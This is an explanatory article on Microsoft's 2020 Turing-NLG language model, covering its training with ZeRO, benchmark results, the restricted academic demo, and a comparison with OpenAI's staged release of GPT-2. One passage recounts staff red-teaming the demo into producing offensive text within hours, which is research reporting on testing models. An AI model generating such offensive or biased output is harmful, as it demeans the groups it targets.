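# Microsoft's Turing-NLG Announcement and Restricted Private Demo (February 2020)

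## What was Turing-NLG, and what did Microsoft announce?

Turing Natural Language Generation (Turing-NLG, or T-NLG) is a language model with 17 billion parameters that Microsoft announced on 10 February 2020, calling it the largest model ever published. Microsoft let a small group of academics try it in a private demo but did not release the model itself. On the same day, it released for free DeepSpeed, the software library that had made the model practical to train.

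A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). It can also write text by adding its prediction to the text and then predicting again. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, and the file of trained parameters is called the weights.

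What outsiders can do with a model depends on the kind of access they get. In a private demo, invited people type into an interface that the developer controls and read the model's output. API access lets outsiders send requests from their own programs, so they can test the model in bulk or build products on it, but the model still runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can filter requests or revoke access. Someone who has the weights can run the model in private, retrain it on other text and share copies, and the developer cannot take it back. Outsiders would still have needed powerful hardware to run T-NLG. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 34 GB, slightly more than fits on one of the 32 GB graphics processors (GPUs) that Microsoft used for training.

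### Project Turing and the announcement

T-NLG came out of Project Turing, a group that worked on Microsoft's products more than on pure research. In a podcast from Microsoft Research (2020), Rangan Majumder, a program manager for the Search and AI group inside the Bing search engine, dated the project to about 2016. Bing's analysts had noticed that full questions were the fastest-growing kind of search. Matching keywords worked poorly on them because a question and its answer often use different words, and the team wanted to know whether deep learning could do better. The team later took up text generation because the passage that answers a question can be long, and Bing sometimes needed to rewrite and shorten it. Majumder recalled that three years before T-NLG, the team's biggest model probably had ten million parameters.

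The plans in Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* post fit that history. Microsoft wrote about using the model to summarize emails and documents, help authors in Office, and make chatbots more fluent. It also argued for large models on economic grounds, saying that training one centrally and sharing it across many tasks is more efficient than training a new model for each.

Microsoft called Turing-NLG the largest "published" model, but it had published only a description of the model and its scores. Microsoft's companion post, *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, more accurately calls it the "largest publicly known" model, and in that sense the record was real. The post lists the competition as OpenAI's GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM at 8.3 billion, and Google's T5 at 11 billion. VentureBeat's *Microsoft trains world's largest Transformer language model* overlooked T5 and put Megatron-LM in second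 place.

Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 10 February 2020. Corby Rosset, an applied scientist at the company, wrote the announcement, and an archived copy of Rosset's *Turing-NLG* (2020) has 13 February at the top. But the stored metadata for Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020) include both a display date of 13 February and an original timestamp of 17:04 GMT on 10 February. The last modification came two seconds after the display time, so an edit on the 13th probably reset the visible date.

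### Design and training run

T-NLG is a transformer, the same kind of neural network as GPT-2, which passes text through a stack of layers with the same structure. Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. T-NLG has 78 layers and a hidden size of 4,256, so each token passes between layers as a list of 4,256 numbers. Its 28 attention heads split the attention step into parallel parts, each handling 152 of those numbers.

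These figures are enough to check the advertised size. Write h for the hidden size. The attention step uses four square tables of parameters with h² entries each. The feed-forward step normally widens the list to four times its length and then narrows it again, which takes two tables of 4h² entries. That makes 12h² per layer, and

12 × 78 × 4,256² ≈ 16.95 billion.

The main part this sum leaves out is the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, which would add about 0.2 billion parameters if T-NLG used the same vocabulary as Megatron-LM. For Megatron-LM itself, with 72 layers and a hidden size of 3,072, the same sum gives 8.15 billion. Adding the table brings that to 8.3 billion, which matches the size that *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reported.

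Microsoft trained T-NLG for 300,000 steps, each using 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the model processed about 157 billion tokens, counting repeats. Microsoft trained on "the same type of data" as NVIDIA, whose collection was 174 GB of text from Wikipedia, news sites, web pages and stories. Shoeybi and colleagues needed 68,507 steps of the same size to go through NVIDIA's collection once. If Microsoft's collection was about as large, T-NLG went through it a little more than four times.

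Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough figure for computation. The usual rule is six operations per parameter per token: two when the model makes its prediction, and about four when training works backwards to find the corrections. For T-NLG that is

6 × 17 billion × 157 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²² operations.

The rule is approximate, but it comes reasonably close on a known case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, puts the training of a 2.7-billion-parameter version at roughly 50 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). The rule gives 56. It gives about 186 for T-NLG, and about twenty times that for the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

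Microsoft trained Turing-NLG on 16 NVIDIA DGX-2 systems with 16 V100 GPUs each, or 256 GPUs in total, according to NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language Model*. Microsoft's engineers later reported a speed of 41.4 trillion operations per second per GPU. At that speed, training would have taken around two and a half weeks, or more than three if the figure includes operations that the GPUs repeat to save memory.

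### How ZeRO cut the split from 16 GPUs to 4

Memory was the main obstacle. Training takes far more of it than running a finished model does, and Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted where it goes. Each parameter needs 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, at reduced precision
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the correction that the current batch of text calls for
- 12 bytes for the optimizer, the routine that applies the corrections. It keeps a full-precision copy of the parameter and two running averages, at 4 bytes each.

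For 17 billion parameters this comes to 272 GB, against 32 GB on a GPU.

Engineers had two standard ways to spread training across GPUs. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, and the GPUs then average their gradients. This is fast but saves no memory. Model parallelism, which Megatron-LM uses, saves memory by splitting each layer across several GPUs. However, the GPUs must exchange results inside every layer, and each GPU works less efficiently as the slices get thinner.

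If 4 GPUs share one copy of T-NLG, each holds 4.25 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, that takes 68 GB, more than twice what fits on one GPU. With 8 GPUs, each needs 34 GB, which is still too much. With 16, each needs 17 GB, which leaves room for the intermediate results of the calculation. Without another way to save memory, a model of this size therefore needed to be split across 16 GPUs.

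ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), a part of DeepSpeed, supplied the trick. With four GPUs to a copy, 256 GPUs hold 64 copies of the model, and ordinary data parallelism would have all 64 store identical optimizer data. ZeRO gives each copy one sixty-fourth of that data to look after. After every batch, each copy updates only the parameters in its own share, and then the copies send one another the results, so that all of them hold the complete updated model again. Each GPU still stores 4 bytes for every parameter in its slice, but of the optimizer's 12 bytes it now stores only 12/64:

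4.25 billion × (4 + 12/64) bytes ≈ 17.8 GB.

The formula comes from the ZeRO paper, and measurements there support it. With a four-way split on 256 GPUs, the largest model Rajbhandari and colleagues could train had 5 billion parameters without ZeRO and 25 billion with it.

The smaller split also made training faster. A DGX-2 system could now hold four copies of the model instead of one, and so could process four times as much text per step. Microsoft reported three times the throughput, and said that Megatron-LM alone would have needed 1,024 GPUs for the same batch of 512 sequences. The comparison is partly hypothetical, as the company acknowledged. Megatron-LM has to divide the attention heads evenly among the GPUs, so it could not have split this model's 28 heads across 16 GPUs.

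Microsoft's engineers have given two slightly different accounts of which version of ZeRO they used. The February post mentions only the first stage, the optimizer sharing just described. According to a May 2020 revision of the ZeRO paper, they used a fuller version that also shares out the gradients. The February account is probably right, because it is more specific and closer to the event, and the first stage is enough to account for the reported figures.

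### Results

Microsoft compared T-NLG mainly with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, on two standard tests. It copied most of NVIDIA's training settings so that size would be the main difference between the models. However, Microsoft planned to lower the learning rate (the size of each correction) over 500,000 steps but stopped training at 300,000, while NVIDIA completed its schedule.

The first test measures perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity reflects how much probability a model gave to the words that actually came next. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of each of those probabilities, averages them, reverses the sign and exponentiates:

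perplexity = exp(−average of log P(next word | preceding words)).

A model that always split its probability evenly among ten words, one of them correct, would score 10. Lower scores are better. The second test, LAMBADA, consists of passages of four or five sentences with the last word missing. The score is the share of missing words the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Parameters | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
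|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, small | 355 million | 19.31 | 45.18% |
| Megatron-LM, medium | 2.5 billion | 12.76 | 61.73% |
| Megatron-LM, large | 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 66.51% |
| T-NLG | 17 billion | 10.21 | 67.98% |

The T-NLG scores appear in *Bigger is Better*, a short research summary of the model. Both narrowly set records. With twice the parameters of the previous record holder, T-NLG scored about 1.5 percentage points higher on LAMBADA. Its lower perplexity means that it gave the correct next word a probability about 6% higher on average, in relative terms.

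Microsoft put more weight on practical tasks. For question answering, it wanted the model to reply in a full sentence rather than highlight a name in a passage, as a search engine would. It asked human annotators to rate the answers for factual and grammatical correctness, because ROUGE, the usual automatic score, only counts how many words and word pairs an answer shares with a reference text. The annotators compared T-NLG with Microsoft's previous system, which used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. Microsoft had at most 100,000 training examples for this task and reported that T-NLG outperformed the old system after training on a few thousand. The result was useful to Bing, but it is little evidence of how T-NLG compared with its actual rivals, since the test did not include T5 or GPT-2.

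Microsoft trained the model further on nearly every public summarization dataset, about four million examples, and compared its ROUGE scores with those of PEGASUS, another recent transformer, and earlier record holders. Microsoft called ROUGE flawed because there are many good ways to summarize a text, and published sample summaries for readers to judge. One of them, of a Microsoft post about carbon emissions, is fluent but announces the company's new climate fund twice. T-NLG also wrote the short summary that opens the announcement.

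The LAMBADA record lasted less than four months. In May 2020 Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA without examples and 86.4% when first shown some solved ones. T-NLG also had no examples when it scored 67.98%, so 76.2% is the fair comparison. With examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat T-NLG's score. The examples help partly because they show that the missing word must end the passage, and a plain language model's input does not otherwise indicate this. Brown and colleagues did not test GPT-3 against the WikiText-103 record because that benchmark is drawn from Wikipedia, whose text was in GPT-3's training data.

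GPT-3 also added evidence to a debate that T-NLG had helped to start. Some researchers had concluded from the 1.5 points gained by doubling Megatron-LM's size that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then gained eight points with a further tenfold increase in parameters, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, at least for models of this size. The gains on this test did shrink later. T-NLG's successor, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and scored 76.56%, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

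## Who could use Turing-NLG, and what reasons did Microsoft give?

Microsoft explained who could use T-NLG, and why, in one sentence of its announcement. It was letting a few academics use a private demo for "initial testing and feedback". These users could try free-form writing, question answering and summarization. In the summary at the top of the post, the demo is also for "research purposes", but T-NLG wrote that summary, so the phrase is poor evidence of what Microsoft intended.

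The post contains nothing about misuse, bias or safety. The closest Microsoft came to admitting a weakness was a remark that automatic checks of factual correctness still needed work. Microsoft also didn't say how many academics would get the demo, who they were, how it had picked them, or what they could publish about it. There was no way to apply for the demo. The sign-up link at the end of the post is for a private preview of Semantic Search, another Project Turing product.

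Anyone could read the post, which included training settings, scores and sample outputs, and download the DeepSpeed code. Microsoft did not release the weights or the training data. An outside lab with a few hundred GPUs could therefore have trained a similar model but could not have examined Microsoft's.

A full research paper might have filled some of the gaps. When a reporter for The Register asked about one, a spokesperson said that "no additional papers" were anticipated and had no details to share about future plans. The resulting article, *Meet Clippy 9000*, concluded that Microsoft might never release the model, and that the model's scores were hard to verify because Microsoft had not explained its testing method. The second complaint is a little harsh, since the main benchmarks were public and Microsoft had described much of its setup, but nobody outside Microsoft could rerun the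 tests without the weights. Rangan Majumder, the Bing program manager, made a similar point about the whole field a few weeks later. He told Microsoft Research that a paper is often not reproducible, whereas "if you open source it, then people can really test it".

### A danger motive in the headlines

The Register said in its headline that Microsoft was refusing to let the model "out of the lab". *Microsoft’s Turing-NLG AI is so scary they will not let it out* (2020), published by Fudzilla a day later, closely follows The Register's article, including the spokesperson's answer about future plans, but offers no evidence that anyone at Microsoft found the model scary. Fudzilla also made a stronger claim about the papers than The Register had, saying Microsoft was "refusing" to release them.

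Other outlets were more careful. DevClass wrote that T-NLG "isn't quite ready for public consumption", a fair paraphrase of "initial testing". VentureBeat compared the private demo with the early handling of GPT-2 and of Meena, a Google chatbot, but did not suggest a motive. The comparison with GPT-2 may explain why some assumed that Microsoft restricted T-NLG over fears of misuse, since OpenAI had held GPT-2 back for that reason a year earlier.

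### Majumder's explanation

Microsoft had another reason for restricting access, which it had not announced. Majumder gave it on the company's podcast on 25 March 2020, after the host asked what about the work kept him up at night. He said that large models pick up prejudices from the human-written text they learn from. He then said that the T-NLG team had built a demo page and "wanted to share the demo with everybody". Just before doing so, he asked a few colleagues who were good at hacking to try to break it. Within a couple of hours, they had got it to produce offensive text.

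Majumder reasoned that members of the public could easily do the same, and that one or two bad examples "would just wash away all the good things that it could do". He said this was why they "decided to release it in a controlled way".

Majumder was afraid that the model would write something inappropriate and that this would be all anyone remembered, whereas the worry in Fudzilla's headline was about people using a model to deceive others at scale. His fear was at least partly about Microsoft's reputation, though he raised it while talking about ethics and called bias an important problem for the entire AI community.

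He also worried about the opposite risk. He said that nearly all the breakthroughs were coming from a few companies that could afford the computing, and that the field needed to become more inclusive. He saw open-sourcing as part of the answer. To address offensive output, he proposed measuring it first, since teams are good at improving a number once they have one, but he admitted that nobody quite knew how to measure bias.

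### The promise to open-source the Turing models

In an article for its Build developer conference in May 2020, Microsoft wrote that it had released to researchers "the largest publicly available AI language model in the world". The model was not publicly available in any ordinary sense, since the demo was for a few invited academics. The phrase may be a misstatement of "largest publicly known", which Microsoft's engineers had used in February.

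In the same article, Microsoft promised that it would "soon begin open sourcing" its Turing models, along with recipes for training them on Azure, its cloud computing service. It gave no date and did not specify which models. It already had several, including the Turing Natural Language Representation model (T-NLR). Representation models learn to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, and they are better suited to tasks such as ranking search results than to writing.

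Microsoft does not appear to have released T-NLG's weights, then or later. It is less clear whether it opened any of the smaller Turing models under this promise, but its next offers were for restricted access. In September 2020 it invited businesses to sign up for a preview of T-NLR. In the same post, Microsoft said it had "shared" InfoXLM, multilingual research it had built into another Turing model, but that did not amount to opening the whole family. Microsoft did keep releasing tools, including an improved version of DeepSpeed at Build.

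### T-NLG in Bing and in partners' products

In its September post, *Introducing the next wave of AI at Scale innovations in Bing*, which was mainly about search, Microsoft said Bing now used T-NLG to suggest how a query might continue. Bing could look up what earlier users had typed after common openings. For long or unusual openings, it had only been able to finish the current word, but with T-NLG it could suggest a whole phrase that nobody had searched for before.

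This meant running a language model at nearly every keystroke, so Microsoft compressed the model, stored intermediate results for reuse and ran it on specialized hardware. David Carmona, the company's general manager for AI and innovation, described a similar problem with Word's predictive text in a TWIML AI Podcast interview from about 2021, *Accelerating Innovation with AI at Scale with David Carmona*. Word had 300 million users, and Microsoft shrank its multi-billion-parameter models before using them there. Bing's users were therefore probably seeing output from a model much smaller than the 17-billion-parameter original.

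About seven months after the private demo, anyone could read text from a model derived from T-NLG. This partly fits Majumder's account, because a demo for free-form writing accepts any prompt and can answer at length, while a search box only adds a few words to the end of a query. Carmona gave Outlook's suggested email replies as an example of how Microsoft limited the risk in products. The company removed toxic material from the training data, kept the replies short, and used differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person. Even so, he thought the industry was applying such principles "way too late in the pipeline", after training rather than during it.

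Carmona gave no reason for restricting T-NLG. He said Microsoft shares its research through several layers, with open-source release as the first and Azure services and finished products above it.

By October 2021 Microsoft was also selling the technology. Business Insider named two buyers, AvePoint and Volume.ai, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft's Project Turing is Building AI to Rival Google and Open AI*. AvePoint used the Turing model to write quiz questions from teachers' course material and to test companies' employees on internal documents. Ali Alvi, a program manager at Project Turing, said that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had seen the team's progress and decided to offer the model to customers.

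### The Turing Academic Program

In 2021, the Microsoft Turing Academic Program gave academics a more formal route to access, offering selected university teams a private preview of Turing models. This time Microsoft stated its reasons explicitly. It wrote that such models can produce "language fraught with bias, toxic language, and denigration", and it wanted outside researchers to study how the models behaved, look for unintended outcomes and develop ways to reduce harm before any general release. Microsoft called this a "stepwise approach".

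The first phase did not involve T-NLG. Participants worked on T-NLR, and Microsoft planned to add larger and more complex models if that went well. The web page, which Microsoft (2021) created on 5 March of that year, describes five projects at six universities:

- Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco, extracting data from medical notes
- Brown, testing whether slanted wording in a prompt makes a model's output more biased
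- EPFL in Switzerland, making models less reliant on accidental patterns in their training data
- Georgia Tech, measuring and reducing social biases
- the University of Washington, reducing toxic output and studying how models tell real events from fake ones

The second phase had nine projects at seven universities: Carnegie Mellon, EPFL, Harvard, MIT, Michigan, Stanford and the Mila institute in Quebec. Some did use the text-writing models. In Microsoft's *Phase 2 collaborations*, a Carnegie Mellon team proposes to test "TNLG" on kinds of conversation it had not been trained for, and an MIT team wants to make such models cheaper to run. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Saurabh Tiwary, who led the Turing group, write in *Tapping into Large Language Models with Microsoft’s Turing Academic Program* that participants had access to a 530-billion-parameter successor, T-NLGv2,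 and computing time on Azure.

In a post from around the end of 2022, Horvitz and Tiwary gave a different motive for starting the program: the largest models needed more data and computing than university teams could usually get. The two explanations are compatible, since Microsoft could have offered academics access because they lacked computing, and offered it to them before everyone else because of the toxic output.

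The program also led to published research. Horvitz and Tiwary link to several of the papers, including Brown's study of biased wording and Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a broad comparison of models from many developers. By contrast, nobody who tried the 2020 T-NLG demo seems to have published an assessment of it, and Microsoft did not publish the feedback it received. Microsoft has since closed the academic program, with an undated notice on the program's page.

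### What Microsoft and NVIDIA disclosed about the successor

Microsoft and NVIDIA announced the 530-billion-parameter model, Megatron-Turing NLG, on 11 October 2021. Their blog post, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, has a section on bias, which the T-NLG announcement lacked. The companies acknowledged that the model picks up stereotypes from its training data and wrote that anyone using it in production must take measures to limit harm to users. They did not say who would be allowed to use it.

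The January 2022 research paper of the same title reports the measurements. The researchers gave the model prompts that mentioned a gender, an ethnicity or a religion, collected the words it tended to use, and picked out those most distinctive of each group. The words for women included more adjectives about appearance. The results for ethnicity were worse, with more positive adjectives for white people and many "quite offensive" ones for others. The researchers then scored every generated word with a dictionary of positive and negative sentiment, and found considerably more negative language in text about Black people than in text about Asian or white people.

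They called the ethnicity results "clearly unacceptable for deployment". They were more encouraged by the religion results and reported few negative words. However, they used only three prompts, and the ten words most distinctive of Judaism included "money" and "bad". They had trained the model without any countermeasures against bias and concluded that nobody should deploy such a model as it is.

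Microsoft published no test of this kind for T-NLG. T-NLG also learned from large amounts of web text, so it probably would not have done much better, and what Majumder's colleagues found in a couple of hours also suggests this.

### Weighing the possible motives

In February 2020, Microsoft limited the Turing-NLG demo to a few academics and, in a separate decision, withheld the model's weights. There is much better evidence about the demo restriction than about the decision to withhold the weights.

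"Initial testing and feedback" explains why some people got the demo, but not why everyone else was excluded, since a public demo would have brought in far more feedback. Majumder's account does explain the exclusion. He was only one manager, speaking six weeks later on his employer's podcast, but he was involved in the decision, he described a specific test, and his story is not especially flattering to the model or the company. His account may also explain why the announcement didn't address the exclusion, because a company that expects one or two offensive examples to dominate the coverage has little reason to announce that its own staff have already found some.

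Cost probably wasn't why Microsoft restricted the demo. By Majumder's account, the company was ready to open it to everybody until the offensive output turned up. Large models were expensive to run, though. Majumder said that a version of T-NLR with at most 600 million parameters took about 600 milliseconds per run before his engineers cut that to five, and T-NLG was nearly thirty times that size. Cost is an even weaker reason to withhold the weights, because people who download a model run it on their own computers.

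Microsoft gave no reason for withholding the weights. Commercial value is the obvious guess, but the evidence is circumstantial: the product plans in the announcement, the use in Bing and the later sales to partners. Microsoft could also have made money from open models. In May 2020, it said it expected to open-source Turing models and supply recipes for training them on Azure, where customers would pay for the computing.

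Caution about harm would also be a natural reason not to release the model, and a stronger one than for the demo, since Microsoft could not have filtered the output of a model running on someone else's machines. Majumder said that "we can't just let these models out and do inappropriate things", but he was talking about AI models in general, especially in products such as Bing and Office. The academic program's "stepwise approach" comes closer to a policy on release, but Microsoft published it a year after the T-NLG announcement, and it covered the whole Turing family.

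## How did the private demo differ from OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2?

A year before T-NLG, OpenAI also chose not to release a language model, GPT-2, right away. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, and by November 2019 anyone could download the full version. During the release, OpenAI explained its concerns and what it had learned, but Microsoft published no such account of T-NLG.

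### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a research paper and the weights of a small version with 124 million parameters. It kept back the training data, the training code and the larger versions, including the full model with 1.5 billion parameters. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. (Older articles give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, the figures OpenAI used at first.)

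OpenAI gave potential misuse as its reason for staging the release. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that other groups could build the same thing. It expected only to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

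OpenAI did not at first plan to release GPT-2 in stages. Shevlane points out in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that the February 2019 decision looked like a partial release, with a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May and explained that the time between releases would let people study each version, debate its effects on society and see what it led to. OpenAI would then use what they learned to decide about the next version.

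OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners who worked on AI and security. For everyone else, it published roughly 250,000 samples of text generated by GPT-2 for each combination of model size and settings, so researchers could study the full model's output six months before they could run the model.

Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff for the work, an Oxford thesis, and their accounts add a second motive. A senior member, given the pseudonym Cameron, remembered generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop in an airport and being startled by how good it had become. But Cameron also called withholding the model "a symbolic thing". AI was progressing quickly, and OpenAI wanted researchers to start changing their publication norms before the stakes were high. OpenAI was fairly open about this motive. Its February 2019 announcement called the decision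 an experiment and said the field would eventually have to deal with publication norms.

### What the partner studies found

By August, OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognize text from versions of GPT-2 retrained on a specialized subject.

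In the first Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the figure reflects a model with a human editor. It also measures only whether readers found the articles credible, not whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

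Researchers at Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. That is reasonable, because the 774-million version was already public and only the full model's added capability could do new harm. But the same argument would justify almost any release if the steps were small enough, so it works best alongside some limit on the total risk.

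The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist texts, and the retrained models could write propaganda for each ideology. This showed that the misuse was feasible, but not that any extremist group had tried it or would find it better than writing propaganda itself.

The detection results were the least reassuring. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. Its own detector, released in November, caught about 95% of the full model's text.

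If machine-written text is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the articles it flags. Suppose a model wrote 100 of the 10,000 articles on a site, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 95 of the 100, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 human articles, so about five out of six flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 machine-written articles and only about 10 human ones.

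OpenAI therefore released the full model without reaching its own target for detection. It acknowledged this, and argued that detection would also require human judgment and metadata (information about where a text came from). It released the weights partly to help others work on detection.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse by November. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no cases of it, and it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Nine months without a known case is some evidence that the smaller versions were fairly harmless, but well-run disinformation would be hard to spot, particularly with detectors this weak.

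### Hype, exclusion and replication

Many researchers disliked the February decision, and some complained that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Vincent (2019), in *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, quoted Delip Rao, an expert on text generation, who said people had used the words "too dangerous" without much thought or experiment. Rao doubted that better text would help producers of fake news much, since they mostly copy and paste from other stories.

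OpenAI's announcement did not use the phrase "too dangerous." Miles Brundage, a research scientist there, asked critics to separate what OpenAI had said from what others had said about it, but conceded that the company should have distinguished more clearly between GPT-2's abilities and the risks of later models.

Shevlane has a good explanation for why the accusation of hype persisted. To justify withholding a model, a lab has to say that the model can do something new, and other researchers hear that as a claim for scientific credit. GPT-2 was also an incremental advance by the usual measures. One researcher joked that it was "dangerous now" because it had improved the perplexity record on WikiText-103 by 0.8.

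OpenAI made this worse by letting reporters try the model. In a tweet included in The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, Matt Gardner complained that no researchers he knew of had seen the large version. Brundage said that OpenAI had told journalists about the model's weaknesses and hoped they would find more by using it, but that this happened less than OpenAI had expected.

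The complaint about exclusion went beyond the press. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at NVIDIA, argued that the restriction fell on the wrong people, because a government running a propaganda campaign could afford to rebuild GPT-2 but most academics could not. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), Sam Bowman of New York University called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run. Others took OpenAI's side, including Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University, who called the decision "amazingly responsible".

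Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the problem and was thinking of inviting more people to test the model. The partnerships in May at least partly addressed it. Lawfare credited them with reducing the advantage that closed publication gives large institutions over small ones. Still, four research partners are very few compared with the number of people who wanted to study GPT-2.

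Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a more basic case for openness in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, but people who know about photo editing are harder to fool with a fake photo. Zhang therefore argued that the best defense against fake text is to make everyone aware of it, which open models help to do.

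This argument borrows from computer security, where publishing a flaw often gets it fixed. In *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Allan Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. A software company can patch a bug in days, but readers take much longer to become skeptical, and skeptical readers may start to doubt true reports. Zhang allowed for a short delay in some cases, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one of them. OpenAI never gave a firm date.

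The most practical objection to the staged release was that others could replicate the model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in about a week. Leahy wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the model would be released on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. After discussing the plan with others, Leahy kept the model private, but conceded in *Addendum* that releasing it would have had less impact than releasing the original.

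Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models. Shortly after OpenAI's August release, they and their colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they reported perplexities similar to the original's on most datasets and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect the output of large models.

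Google provided the students' computing, so they did not have to find the $50,000. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) report in *Pretrained AI Models* that Google had also given Leahy computing. The replications show that expertise was no barrier, but money still was for people without a sponsor. That barrier later disappeared too. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a similar model at around $20.

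Varshney and colleagues made the related criticism that OpenAI had limited only the distribution of its model and had not paused the research. They argued that knowing something is possible often spurs others on more than a detailed description would. The Brown project fits this argument well. Its researchers set out to copy GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released it.

On the other hand, OpenAI said in August that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet published a full-size version. Some had deliberately held back. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, and the Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, had both adopted staged releases. OpenAI therefore got about six months of delay even though the field had no formal way of coordinating.

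By November the delay offered little protection, because the Brown weights were public and, as OpenAI acknowledged, other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. This makes sense as a demonstration of the method, but it makes the last two months or so weak evidence that waiting prevents harm.

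### How far the comparison with T-NLG holds

VentureBeat's comparison of Turing-NLG with GPT-2 and Google's Meena only partly holds. OpenAI invited reporters to try the full GPT-2, but it also let anyone download the small version from the first day. It later shared the models themselves with partners under a legal agreement. Google was more restrictive than Microsoft and did not offer outsiders even a demo of Meena.

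| | GPT-2 | T-NLG |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Fear of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale | "Initial testing and feedback", with no reason for excluding others |
| What outsiders received | Weights of four sizes in turn, with early access to the larger ones for partners | A demo, without weights |
| Who chose them | Nobody for the public releases; OpenAI for the partners | Microsoft, with no way to apply |
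| Timetable | A review promised within six months; the last release after nine | None |
| Accompanying research | A paper, a technical report, partner studies and a detector | A blog post with scores and samples |
| Final outcome | Full weights public | Weights apparently never released; products and later previews for selected academics |

T-NLG's demo most closely resembles the first three months of GPT-2's rollout, when OpenAI had not yet promised to release anything more. Even then, OpenAI had explained why it was withholding the full model, published a smaller one that worked, and said when it would revisit the decision.

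Microsoft would have had some difficulty copying OpenAI's staged release exactly, because that method needs models of several sizes and Microsoft had described T-NLG in only one. It could have trained smaller versions, though, and one with 1.5 billion parameters would probably have added little risk because the full GPT-2 was already public.

### What each method lets outsiders learn

A researcher who has the weights of several model sizes can rerun the developer's benchmarks and also see how a risk changes as the model grows, as Cornell researchers did with the credibility of generated text. A demo of one model doesn't allow that comparison across sizes.

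Some tests require more control than a demo normally gives. The Middlebury team had to retrain GPT-2 to find out whether it could produce propaganda in bulk, which users cannot do through a web demo. Demos also limit research on detecting generated text. OpenAI found that a detector's accuracy depended heavily on how the model picked each word from its predictions, and that training on text from several picking methods made detectors more reliable. In a private demo, the developer normally chooses the method, and a few users typing by hand cannot collect the hundreds of thousands of samples that OpenAI published.

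A staged release also lets outsiders compare the developer's conduct with its stated plans. OpenAI said in August that it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. Microsoft had made no commitment about T-NLG that people could hold it to.

These advantages have limits. A small model may lack the ability that makes a large one risky, and until November most researchers had to rely on OpenAI and its partners for results on the full GPT-2.

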